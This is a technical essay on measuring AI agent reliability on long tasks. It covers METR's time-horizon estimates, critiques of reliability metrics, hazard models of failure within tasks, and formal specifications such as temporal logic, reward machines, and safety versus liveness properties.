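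The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the ratio between an old agent's horizon and a new one's stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, though. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. In that case the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would have understated the growth.

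So METR's chart is better evidence about how fast agents are improving than about what a particular agent can do. But someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a ten-hour job needs to know what that agent can do.

Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A steep logistic curve gives almost no chance of failure on very easy tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. The curve can only fit these failures by being flatter overall, and a flatter curve may reach 50% at a longer task length. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Using other reasonable curves lowers recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

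METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. That choice often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to a little over 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

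The same note gives a reason to be cautious about the 80% horizon. Giving every agent the same slope *b* predicted results on unseen tasks better than any of the alternatives METR tried, including its usual method. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is just the 50% horizon multiplied by the constant 4^(−1/b), so reporting both gives no extra information about which agent is more dependable. Agents may well differ in how steeply their success falls, but METR's data are too noisy to measure those differences well.

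Nguyen and Fithian start from this shared-slope version and question its assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They write

log(S / (1 − S)) = α − β f(log₂ t),

where α is the agent's ability, β is the common slope, and *f* is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. In METR's model *f* is a straight line. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose the shape, *f* came out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is therefore only slightly harder for an agent than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

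Their fitted models predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope baseline on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from older agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those agents' estimates moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. Current agents are well past the flat stretch. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason in advance to expect *f* to stay straight beyond the suite's longest tasks, which take 30 hours, and METR's November update now extends into that range. A jump in horizon from one week to three could be a small improvement if *f* has another flat stretch there, or a huge one if *f* is steep.

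The 80% horizon also depends on how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A few unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate on short tasks, and a few unusually easy ones raise it on long tasks. The average curve is therefore flatter than the curve for a task of typical difficulty. Suppose GPT-5's curve for typical tasks were twice as steep as its average curve. Its 50% horizon would still be 137 minutes, but its 80% horizon would be 59 minutes instead of 25. The 25-minute figure suits someone who knows only how long the next task would take a person, while the 59-minute figure suits someone who also knows that the task is not unusually hard.

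### Length in three kinds of work

METR's curve treats an hour of human work as the same whatever the work is. *Beyond pass@1*, the reliability framework mentioned earlier, separates length from the type of work. Its 396 tasks cover software engineering, web research and document processing at four lengths of human time: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and over two hours. Each combination of domain and length has 33 tasks. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs. The models include DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5 but none of the strongest commercial ones.

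With the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76% on the shortest tasks and 60%, 51% and 52% on successively longer ones. *Beyond pass@1* defines its "reliability decay curve" as pass^k at each length, but the curves it plots show the success rate on single runs, so they are evidence that success falls with length, not that agents become less consistent.

The framework also gives partial credit. Each task has three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, and a run's score is the total weight of the subtasks completed. In one task the agent has to fix a program that makes too many database queries. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. Partial credit distinguishes an agent that nearly finished from one that never got started, which a pass-or-fail score can't do. But if the tests miss the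 damage, an agent that corrupts the database can score 0.80. A weighted sum works best when the unfinished parts are just missing work that someone can add later.

The average partial-credit scores by domain are as follows.

| Domain | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
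| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

As tasks get longer, software engineering scores halve while document processing scores barely change, probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, because the person spends most of that time reading. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. An agent could therefore have a very long time horizon for document processing and a short one for software engineering.

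Results on short tasks are also a poor guide to results on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both succeed on about 75% of the shortest tasks, but on 55% and 34% of the longest, respectively. Qwen3's success rate therefore falls more as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* presents this as a difference between capability and reliability, but the short-task and long-task figures are both ordinary success rates.

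Some of the decline may come from the test conditions. The harness limited each run to 120,000 input tokens, which long tasks are more likely to reach. Test conditions also distorted an early trial, in which three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short tasks but before the long ones. This raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%, and the full study replaced these models with paid versions.

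The second harness gave agents a scratchpad for notes. The scratchpad helped none of the ten models on tasks over 30 minutes, and lowered Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score by 0.14. *Beyond pass@1* suggests that writing notes and rereading them at every turn used up steps and context. This is evidence against only one simple form of memory.

*Beyond pass@1* also concludes that success generally falls faster than it would if every step carried the same independent risk of failure, but its results don't support this. Its calculation treats tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long as the shortest ones, so a model that succeeds on 76% of the shortest tasks should succeed on 0.76⁴, or about 33%, of the longer ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on only 22%, but eight of the ten models did better than the calculation predicts for them. The longer tasks take people at least six times as long as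 the shortest ones, and when the calculation uses six instead of four, all ten models did better than predicted.

Its advice to split long tasks into short ones has a similar problem. It estimates that a chain of short segments would succeed about as often as a single short task, which for DeepSeek V3 is 93% of the time. But every segment has to succeed, so with four independent segments the chance is 0.93⁴, or about 74%. That is below the 80% that DeepSeek V3 achieved on the longest tasks without splitting. Splitting can still help if something checks each segment and the agent can redo the ones that fail.

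### The variance ratio

Another of the framework's measures, the variance amplification factor, is supposed to show whether long tasks make an agent less predictable. It is the variance of success across tasks longer than 30 minutes, divided by the variance across shorter tasks. The four strongest models had ratios of 2.4 to 2.6, and the other six had 1.3 or less. *Beyond pass@1* therefore calls a high ratio a sign of capability and recommends models with both a high ratio and a high success rate on long tasks.

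The ratio has a simpler explanation. As with the original consistency formula, the variance follows from the success rate *p*, and p(1 − p) is close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1. The strong models nearly always solve the short tasks, so they have a very small number in the denominator. The success rates alone come close to reproducing the published ratios:

| Model | Success, under 30 min | Success, over 30 min | Ratio of p(1 − p) | Published ratio |
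|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
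| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The recommendation to prefer a high ratio can therefore favour the worse agent. If MiniMax M2.5 improved until it also solved 93.9% of the long tasks, its ratio would fall to 1 from about 2.4.

The ratio also uses the variance across tasks, which can be high even for a perfectly steady agent. It therefore does not measure how much results vary from run to run, although *Beyond pass@1* interprets it that way. To find out whether length makes an agent erratic, an evaluator would have to run each task several times and check whether mixed results become more common on longer tasks, after allowing for the change in the success rate.

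### Detecting a meltdown

On a long task, an agent that has been making sensible progress may start repeating the same calls, contradicting what it saw earlier or inventing the results of its tools. *Beyond pass@1* calls this a meltdown and tries to detect it automatically from the mix of tools the agent uses. For each stretch of five tool calls, it calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of calls that went to tool *i*. Five calls to one tool give an entropy of 0, and five calls to five different tools give 2.32 bits. The detector reports a meltdown the first time the entropy is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps before.

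DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the best partial-credit scores on the longest tasks, but the detector also flagged them most often there, in 19% and 13% of runs. It flagged 4% of Kimi K2.5's runs and none of the other seven models' runs. *Beyond pass@1* attributes this "paradox" to strong models trying ambitious strategies, which sometimes lead them to call the same tool again and again.

Calling one tool again and again lowers the entropy, so that can't be the explanation. Five calls divided among three tools give at most 1.52 bits, so the detector reacts only when an agent uses at least four different tools. An agent stuck on a single tool scores 0, while one that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads another file scores 1.92 bits, though this is a sensible way to fix a bug. The harness also stops any run that makes the same call with the same arguments three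 times within six steps, which cuts off some of the clearest loops before they develop.

The strongest models may use a wider variety of tools. A better detector would flag unusually low entropy as well as high, and would compare each call's arguments with those of earlier calls. This would distinguish an agent working through twenty different files from one that is probably stuck rereading the same file.

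## Whether failure risk changes within a task

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and the usual explanation is that a small risk at each step adds up. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the standard calculation. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability 0.99^n, which is about 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

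The same arithmetic has a hopeful side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length of the task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of an error-free run falls to *s* after

ln s / ln p

steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which a test of single steps might barely detect, makes the agent good for tasks ten times as long.

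The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, errors are independent, the agent never recovers from an error, and a single error ruins the task. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real agents. Sinha and colleagues make much the same assumptions, but they state them openly and use them only for illustration.

### Testing the premises

Agents do recover from errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled the errors in 1,794 coding runs on Terminal-Bench, from seven models and three harnesses. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often, but the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of successful research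 runs, though some of those errors may have been harmless rather than repaired.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* seems to support the opposite conclusion. A problem was flagged in 31% of the 95 failed runs it examined, and no response removed the problem. But a study of failed runs will miss most recoveries, because a run that recovers usually succeeds.

One way to fix the formula is to count only the errors that the agent doesn't correct. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and corrects 70% of its errors, its uncorrected error rate is 0.3% per step, and its chance of success over 100 steps is 74% instead of 37%. A test of isolated steps can't measure this rate, because it gives the agent no chance to notice a mistake later.

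Whether every step is equally risky is harder to assess. The failed coding runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. A constant risk would produce much of this pattern, so it isn't strong evidence that risk falls as a run goes on. About 34% of all the runs succeeded. If every run had 27 equally risky steps and that share got through them all, half of these errors would come by about step 10. The actual median of step 7 is somewhat earlier, but perhaps only because some tasks were beyond the agent from the start.

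Many runs also fail without a single fatal error. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's chance of success changed during failed attempts to fix real software bugs. They rebuilt the state of each run at many points and restarted the agent repeatedly from each one, about 331 times per run in total. In 17 of 47 failed runs, one step accounted for at least half of the drop in the chance of success, while in the other 30 the drop was spread over several steps. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, often while the agent was still reading files and settling on a diagnosis.

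Some of this erosion may come from the limit on steps, since a restart late in a run has fewer steps left. When Shen and colleagues repeated the test on ten runs with the full allowance, eight kept the same shape. They also found 30 runs in which restarting looked better than continuing. Fresh attempts with the remaining steps succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. A run can therefore be going badly long before it has definitely failed, which the compounding formula cannot represent.

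### Errors that breed errors

Errors are not independent either. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that after a tool call that strays from a task's usual path, the next call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray too. Some of this correlation could arise because some tasks make detours more likely at every step. Sinha and colleagues have cleaner evidence because they inserted the errors themselves.

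Their task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists words with a number for each, and at every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as they planted more errors. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

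Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue whatever pattern is in their context. They also found it in three agent benchmarks with more realistic tasks. But the effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It may therefore be a smaller problem for current agents, which mostly use reasoning models.

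Self-conditioning, often given as a reason for pessimism about long tasks, can't lower the chance of an error-free run, because it begins only after the agent has made an error. If any error is fatal, success depends on the agent's accuracy when its history contains no errors. Self-conditioning lowers the success rate on tasks where the agent could have repaired its first mistake but makes several more instead.

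The 37% figure can be too low if errors cluster. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors in 1,000 runs of 100 steps, an average error rate of 1% per step. If the errors are independent, about 37% of runs have no errors. If they come in bursts of ten, they affect at most 100 runs, so at least 90% of runs have no errors.

### Ord's half-life

Most agents' work doesn't divide into equal steps. Survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail, avoids this problem by treating a task as continuous. If S(t) is again the success rate on tasks of length *t*, the hazard is

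h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t),

the risk of failing in the next small stretch, given no failure so far, per unit of length.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent's hazard is roughly constant for each minute that a human would need. Setting h(t) = λ and S(0) = 1 gives

S(t) = e^(−λt).

Every agent then has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The length at which success equals *p* is −ln p / λ, so

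t_p / t_50 = ln p / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. METR's original 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes. From this, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, where METR measured 15, and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds.

Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter fewer, but called the result suggestive and asked for a formal comparison. People's results already looked different. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which is actually the figure for six hours.)

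A formal comparison came in January 2026, when Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to the data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here *s* sets the scale, and κ determines whether the hazard stays constant (κ = 1), falls (κ < 1) or rises (κ > 1) during a task. κ was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Because of these results, Ord abandoned the constant-hazard assumption twelve days later in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

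The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. The table shows three agents, each with a 50% horizon of two hours. The logistic curve uses GPT-5's slope from METR's original results, *b* = 0.81.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 104 seconds | 39 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6 seconds | 18 minutes | 20% |
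| METR's logistic, *b* = 0.81 | 25 seconds | 22 minutes | 25% |

Ord notes that Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data almost equally well, but the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time) can be a twentieth of the logistic estimate. These curves therefore don't support a confident estimate of the 99% horizon.

### Easy and hard tasks together

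A hazard curve can fall over time even if the risk of failure doesn't fall within any single task. If the risk did fall within a task, an agent that had completed the first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the second, which would help on long tasks.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The overall success rate at length *t* is then

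S(t) = ½e^(−0.1t) + ½e^(−t).

The agent's overall success rate is 64% on one-hour tasks and 31% on five-hour tasks. If all tasks were alike, a 64% success rate at one hour would imply only 10% at five hours. The hazard calculated from the overall curve falls from 0.55 per hour at the start to 0.11 at five hours, because at that length the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks, and another hour adds failures almost only among the easy ones.

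Real tasks vary widely in difficulty, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed. Shen and colleagues' agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. It solved 77 of them on every attempt and never solved 28.

Recording when an agent fails doesn't remove the problem by itself. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, with 20 chances to take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one. About 6% of agents gave in at the outset and 18% gave in at some point, so the average risk at each later step was less than 1%. But these totals combine eight model families and 64 sets of conditions. The most impulsive combinations of model and conditions drop out first, so the average risk would fall even if no agent became more patient.

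Ord's 2025 paper warned about mixed difficulty in a footnote. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how much it matters. (This Zhao is not an author of the Terminal-Bench study.) Zhao gives each task a frailty *Z*, an unobserved difficulty factor that multiplies its hazard and applies to every run. The task's success probability is

exp(−Z(t/s)^k),

where *k* plays the part of κ but describes a single task instead of the average over many. If the overall curve is logistic with slope *b*, as METR's is, then any *k* equal to *b* or larger could have produced it, given a suitable spread of difficulty. GPT-5's slope of 0.81 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. If the curve is a Weibull one, the same holds for any *k* of at least κ. Hamilton's estimates consequently can't show that the hazard falls within a task, and more data of the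 same kind wouldn't help.

### What pairs of runs add

Repeated runs of the same task give some of the missing information, because they share its difficulty. If one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), two independent runs both succeed with the square of that:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is the success probability of one run on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over *Z* preserves this relationship. With *t* on a log₂ axis, the pass^2 curve is therefore the single-run curve shifted by 1/k.

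In the example with easy and hard tasks, pass^2 at one hour and the single-run success rate at two hours are both 48%. Succeeding in both of two runs of a task is therefore as hard as succeeding in one run of a task twice as long, which correctly gives *k* = 1. If the hazard fell within tasks, pass^2 at one hour would match the single-run success rate on tasks longer than two hours.

Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the strongest models, there was often evidence of a rising one. In METR's original data, the 95% intervals for 1/k were entirely below 1 for all five leading models. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, to guard against problems such as a shared server fault. In the later, larger suite, the intervals were entirely below 1 for three of the five leading models with enough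 data. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, they were entirely below 1 for none of the ten. According to Zhao, an anonymous paper under review independently reached similar results with another method.

These estimates look odd if they describe what happens within a task. GPT-5's estimate in the original data is about *k* = 3.7. At that value, doubling the length of a task that GPT-5 completes 90% of the time would cut its success rate to 25%. The estimate is high because repeated runs of the same task so often have the same outcome. This could mean that the hazard rises steeply as GPT-5 works, or that tasks that take humans longer are harder for GPT-5 from the start.

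### The prefix assumption

Treating *k* as a property of work inside a task requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can't test it properly because METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths.

For example, suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 60% of 48-step tasks that begin with the same 24 steps. It may get through the first half of the long task 90% of the time, then fail in the second half in a third of those runs. Or the longer task may distract it from the start, so that it gets through the first half only 75% of the time, then completes the second half in 80% of those runs. Both give 60%. Zhao proves that whenever the final results are compatible with the prefix assumption, no analysis of them alone can reveal that the assumption is false,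 so testing it requires checking runs partway through.

Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by a number from one list and adds a number from the other. Each problem has a 24-step version and a 48-step version that begins with the same 24 steps. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length, with reasoning turned on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. Its accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version for 65 problems, higher for 17 and equal for 18.

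Zhao preregistered the experiments, which means fixing the main tests before seeing the results, although the plans did not go to an outside registry. The replications used new problems and gave the same answer:

| Experiment | Shared steps, total steps in longer version | Drop in success on shared steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24, 48 | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same settings | 24, 48 | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
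| Replication, recommended settings | 24, 48 | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Third set of problems, recommended settings | 24, 48 | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48, 96 | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

The second model gave no readable answer in 69 of its 800 longest runs, and these runs counted as failures. Even if all 69 had been right on the shared steps, the drop would still be at least 22.8 points.

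Longer input explains much of the drop in success. Zhao separated the effect of longer input from that of longer output by giving the models the full lists but asking for only the first half of the answers. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists alone lowered success by 11.5 points, more than the total drop of 9.5 points. Asking for more answers lowered it by another 1.3 points, though that estimate is uncertain, and an extra sentence in the prompt appeared to raise it by 3.3. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points, and asking for more answers for another 11.4. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far too few to cause the usual problems with long contexts. But they also made the model write about 1.4 times as much, so the cause may be either the harder lookup or the longer reasoning.

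The hazard also rose within the long runs for at least some of the problems. If the average hazard had stayed level or fallen, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it averaged 50 percentage points below that square. For gpt-oss-20b, the equivalent gap over 96 steps was 13 points. This check needs no prefix assumption because it compares two points in the same runs.

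The later steps were not harder in themselves. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, the failure rate returned to about that of a short task. Estimates based only on final results also overstated the rise in failure risk, giving *k* = 5.2 in the first replication, compared with 3.6 from checks within the runs. GPT-5's figure of 3.7 could be too high for the same reason, though nobody knows by how much.

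These are small models doing sums, so it would be rash to apply the numbers to agents, but the mechanism seems likely to carry over. An agent given two weeks to improve a whole billing system starts with a longer brief and more code to read than an agent asked only to fix one discount rule. It may therefore do worse on that rule, even if it works on the rule first.

### Building a long task from its parts

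*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, rightly warns that competence at the parts of a task doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole. As an explanation, it suggests that success falls faster than a constant hazard would predict because agents rarely undo early errors. This is weaker, because a constant hazard already assumes that they never do. METR's results, which the review cites in support, mostly show success beyond the 50% horizon falling more slowly than a constant hazard implies.

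For a task in two parts, one formula always holds:

P(both succeed) = P(first succeeds) × P(second succeeds, given that the first did).

Both probabilities must be measured within runs of the whole task. In Zhao's pilot, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 87% of 24-step problems, and squaring that rate predicts 76% success on 48 steps. But the model got even the first 24 steps right in only 72% of the 48-step runs.

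Multiplying average success rates can also underestimate success on the whole task. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the success rate is 64% at one hour, which predicts 40% at two hours, but the true figure is 48%. An agent that repairs earlier mistakes in later parts would exceed the prediction by more. Without testing the whole task, an evaluator can't tell whether the product is too high or too low.

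Designing the task to fit the premises works better. A million-step run has an even chance of finishing without an error only if there are fewer than seven errors per ten million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing a run of this length by splitting the task into the smallest possible steps, having agents handle them one at a time, and correcting errors along the way. The method works only if, at each step, a correct answer is likely to appear among the samples and no wrong answer is more likely. Keeping the steps small and separate also limits how much the length of the whole task can affect each one.

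The billing project would be hard to run this way because nobody has a list of the steps, and much of the work is deciding what they should be. Resampling also doesn't help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, as may have happened on some of the 28 bugs that Shen and colleagues' agent never fixed.

Zhao recommends that benchmark designers build tasks of different lengths with the same opening, and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed point. This is easy for a chain of sums, but on an open-ended project one agent may begin with discounts and another with card payments, so their runs have no common first half. An evaluator could still require every agent to start with the same small change, then compare how often agents complete it correctly as a separate task and as the start of the full project.

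## Writing success down as a formal specification

To check whether a run is still correct partway through, an evaluator needs a definition of "correct" that a program can apply. A specification is a statement of success precise enough for a program to check it against a trajectory or an end state. If φ is a specification and τ is the trajectory of a run, an agent's reliability is

P(τ ⊨ φ),

the probability that a run satisfies φ. Once somebody has chosen φ, measures such as pass^k need no further judgement about what counts as success.

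### Four ways to specify the billing project

The simplest specification is a predicate on the end state, meaning a condition that is true or false of whatever the agent leaves behind. For the billing system, it could require the new code to pass the tests and to reproduce every invoice from the past year to the cent. But this predicate could miss an outage. If the agent takes billing offline on day 5 and restores it on day 6, the end state may be the same as if billing had stayed online.

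Linear temporal logic (LTL) covers the whole trajectory. It starts from propositions, such as "the agent deploys the new code", that are true or false at each step. It combines them with "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and operators for time. On a finite trajectory, the main operators mean the following:

- G p, or "always p": p is true at every step.
- F p, or "eventually p": p is true at one or more steps.
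- p U q, or "p until q": q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it.

The company could write

¬deploy U tests_pass,

which in plain words is "the agent does not deploy the new code until the tests pass, and they do pass at some point". It could also write

G(double_charge → F refund),

or "whenever the system charges a customer twice, a refund follows sooner or later". A checker needs a separate copy of this rule for each customer, because otherwise a refund to one customer would satisfy it for all of them.

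A reward machine keeps track of stages. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a finite state machine that lays open the structure of a reward. Events move the machine from one stage to another, and the reward for an action depends on the current stage. A machine for the billing project could look like this:

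| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Tests pass | Ready to deploy | 0 |
| Rewriting | Agent deploys the new code | Failed | 0 |
| Ready to deploy | Agent deploys the new code | Live | 0 |
| Live | Seventh night of correct invoices | Complete | 1 |
| Any unfinished stage | Outage | Failed | 0 |

Deploying the new code means failure in one stage and progress in another. The machine also records how far an unfinished run got.

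A probabilistic requirement allows for some failures:

P≥0.95 [¬outage U complete],

or "with probability at least 0.95, the agent completes the project and no outage happens before then". No single run can satisfy or break this requirement, because it concerns the whole distribution of runs. A program called a model checker can calculate the probability from a Markov chain, which *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) defines as a set of states with a probability of moving from each one to each other. Suppose each of 14 nights carries an independent 0.5% risk of an outage, and the agent always finishes after the last of them. The probability of no outage is 0.995^14, or about 93%, so the agent misses the requirement. It would need a nightly risk below about 0.37%.

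According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents, although the agents' random behaviour makes safety "a matter of probability".

### What a finite record can refute

Some specifications can expose a failure while a run is still going, and others can't. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this distinction precise for computer programs. A safety property forbids something bad, and a liveness property requires something good. Let σ be an infinite execution, σᵢ its first *i* states and β a continuation. P is a safety property if, whenever σ breaks P, there is some *i* for which

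σᵢβ ⊭ P for every β.

Every violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can repair it. P is a liveness property if, for every finite record α,

αβ ⊨ P for some β,

so it is never too late for the good thing to happen.

"The system never charges a customer twice" is a safety property, because a log with one double charge refutes it. "Every double charge eventually leads to a refund" is a liveness property. No finite log can refute it, since the refund could still arrive after the log ends. A safety property needn't involve harm, so "the agent never indents with tabs" is one too.

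Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The rule about deployment, for example, combines "no deployment before the tests pass" with "the tests eventually pass". The liveness property matters because a system can often satisfy the safety property by doing nothing. In *Liveness*, Lamport gives the example of an algorithm meant to prevent two processes from being in a critical section at the same time, which trivially succeeds because no process ever enters. Similarly, an agent that does nothing for two weeks never deploys before the tests pass.

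*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes monitors that give one of three verdicts at each step: satisfied, violated, or neither yet. On a record with no fixed end, a monitor for the refund rule can only ever give "neither yet", because a missing refund could still arrive and a later double charge could go unrefunded. Adding a deadline lets the monitor report a violation. "A refund follows within 30 days" is a safety property, because 30 days without a refund violates the rule whatever happens afterward.

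Another solution is to treat the end of the run as the end of the record. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), the supervising software counts any duty still pending when the session ends as a failure. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and stops the agent from declaring itself finished while it has an open duty, up to a limit on the number of calls.

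These solutions work for refunds and bookings, but not for a goal such as "eventually, the average change takes less than 30 hours". Every agent fails if the record ends with the run on day 14, even one that did the job perfectly, and no agent can fail if the record never ends. A one-year deadline makes failure possible, but a failed project may just look unfinished until the year is nearly over. The deadline can also change the verdict. If the maintainers struggle with the new code for three months and then get used to it, the agent may fail with a three-month deadline but pass with a twelve-month one. With either deadline, the record has to continue long after the agent stops, so the specification no longer describes only the agent's trajectory.

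Reasoning about a program can sometimes prove properties that observing its runs cannot. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks an agent's whole generated plan against temporal properties before the plan runs. Proving a liveness property this way typically involves finding a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever, such as the number of customers still waiting for a refund, and nobody has found such a quantity for maintainability.

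### Tasks that no reward can express

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not the history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether such a reward can express any task. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that captures them. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position, so the reward can't depend on which way the agent moved before.

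The billing project has a similar case. Suppose the agent must choose naming style A or B for the invoice code and then again for the discount code, and either style is fine as long as both parts match. Suppose also that the state shows which part the agent is working on but not its earlier choice. When the agent reaches the discount code, the reward must be higher for whichever style the invoice code uses. A reward based only on the state and the current choice can't meet this requirement, because neither includes the earlier choice.

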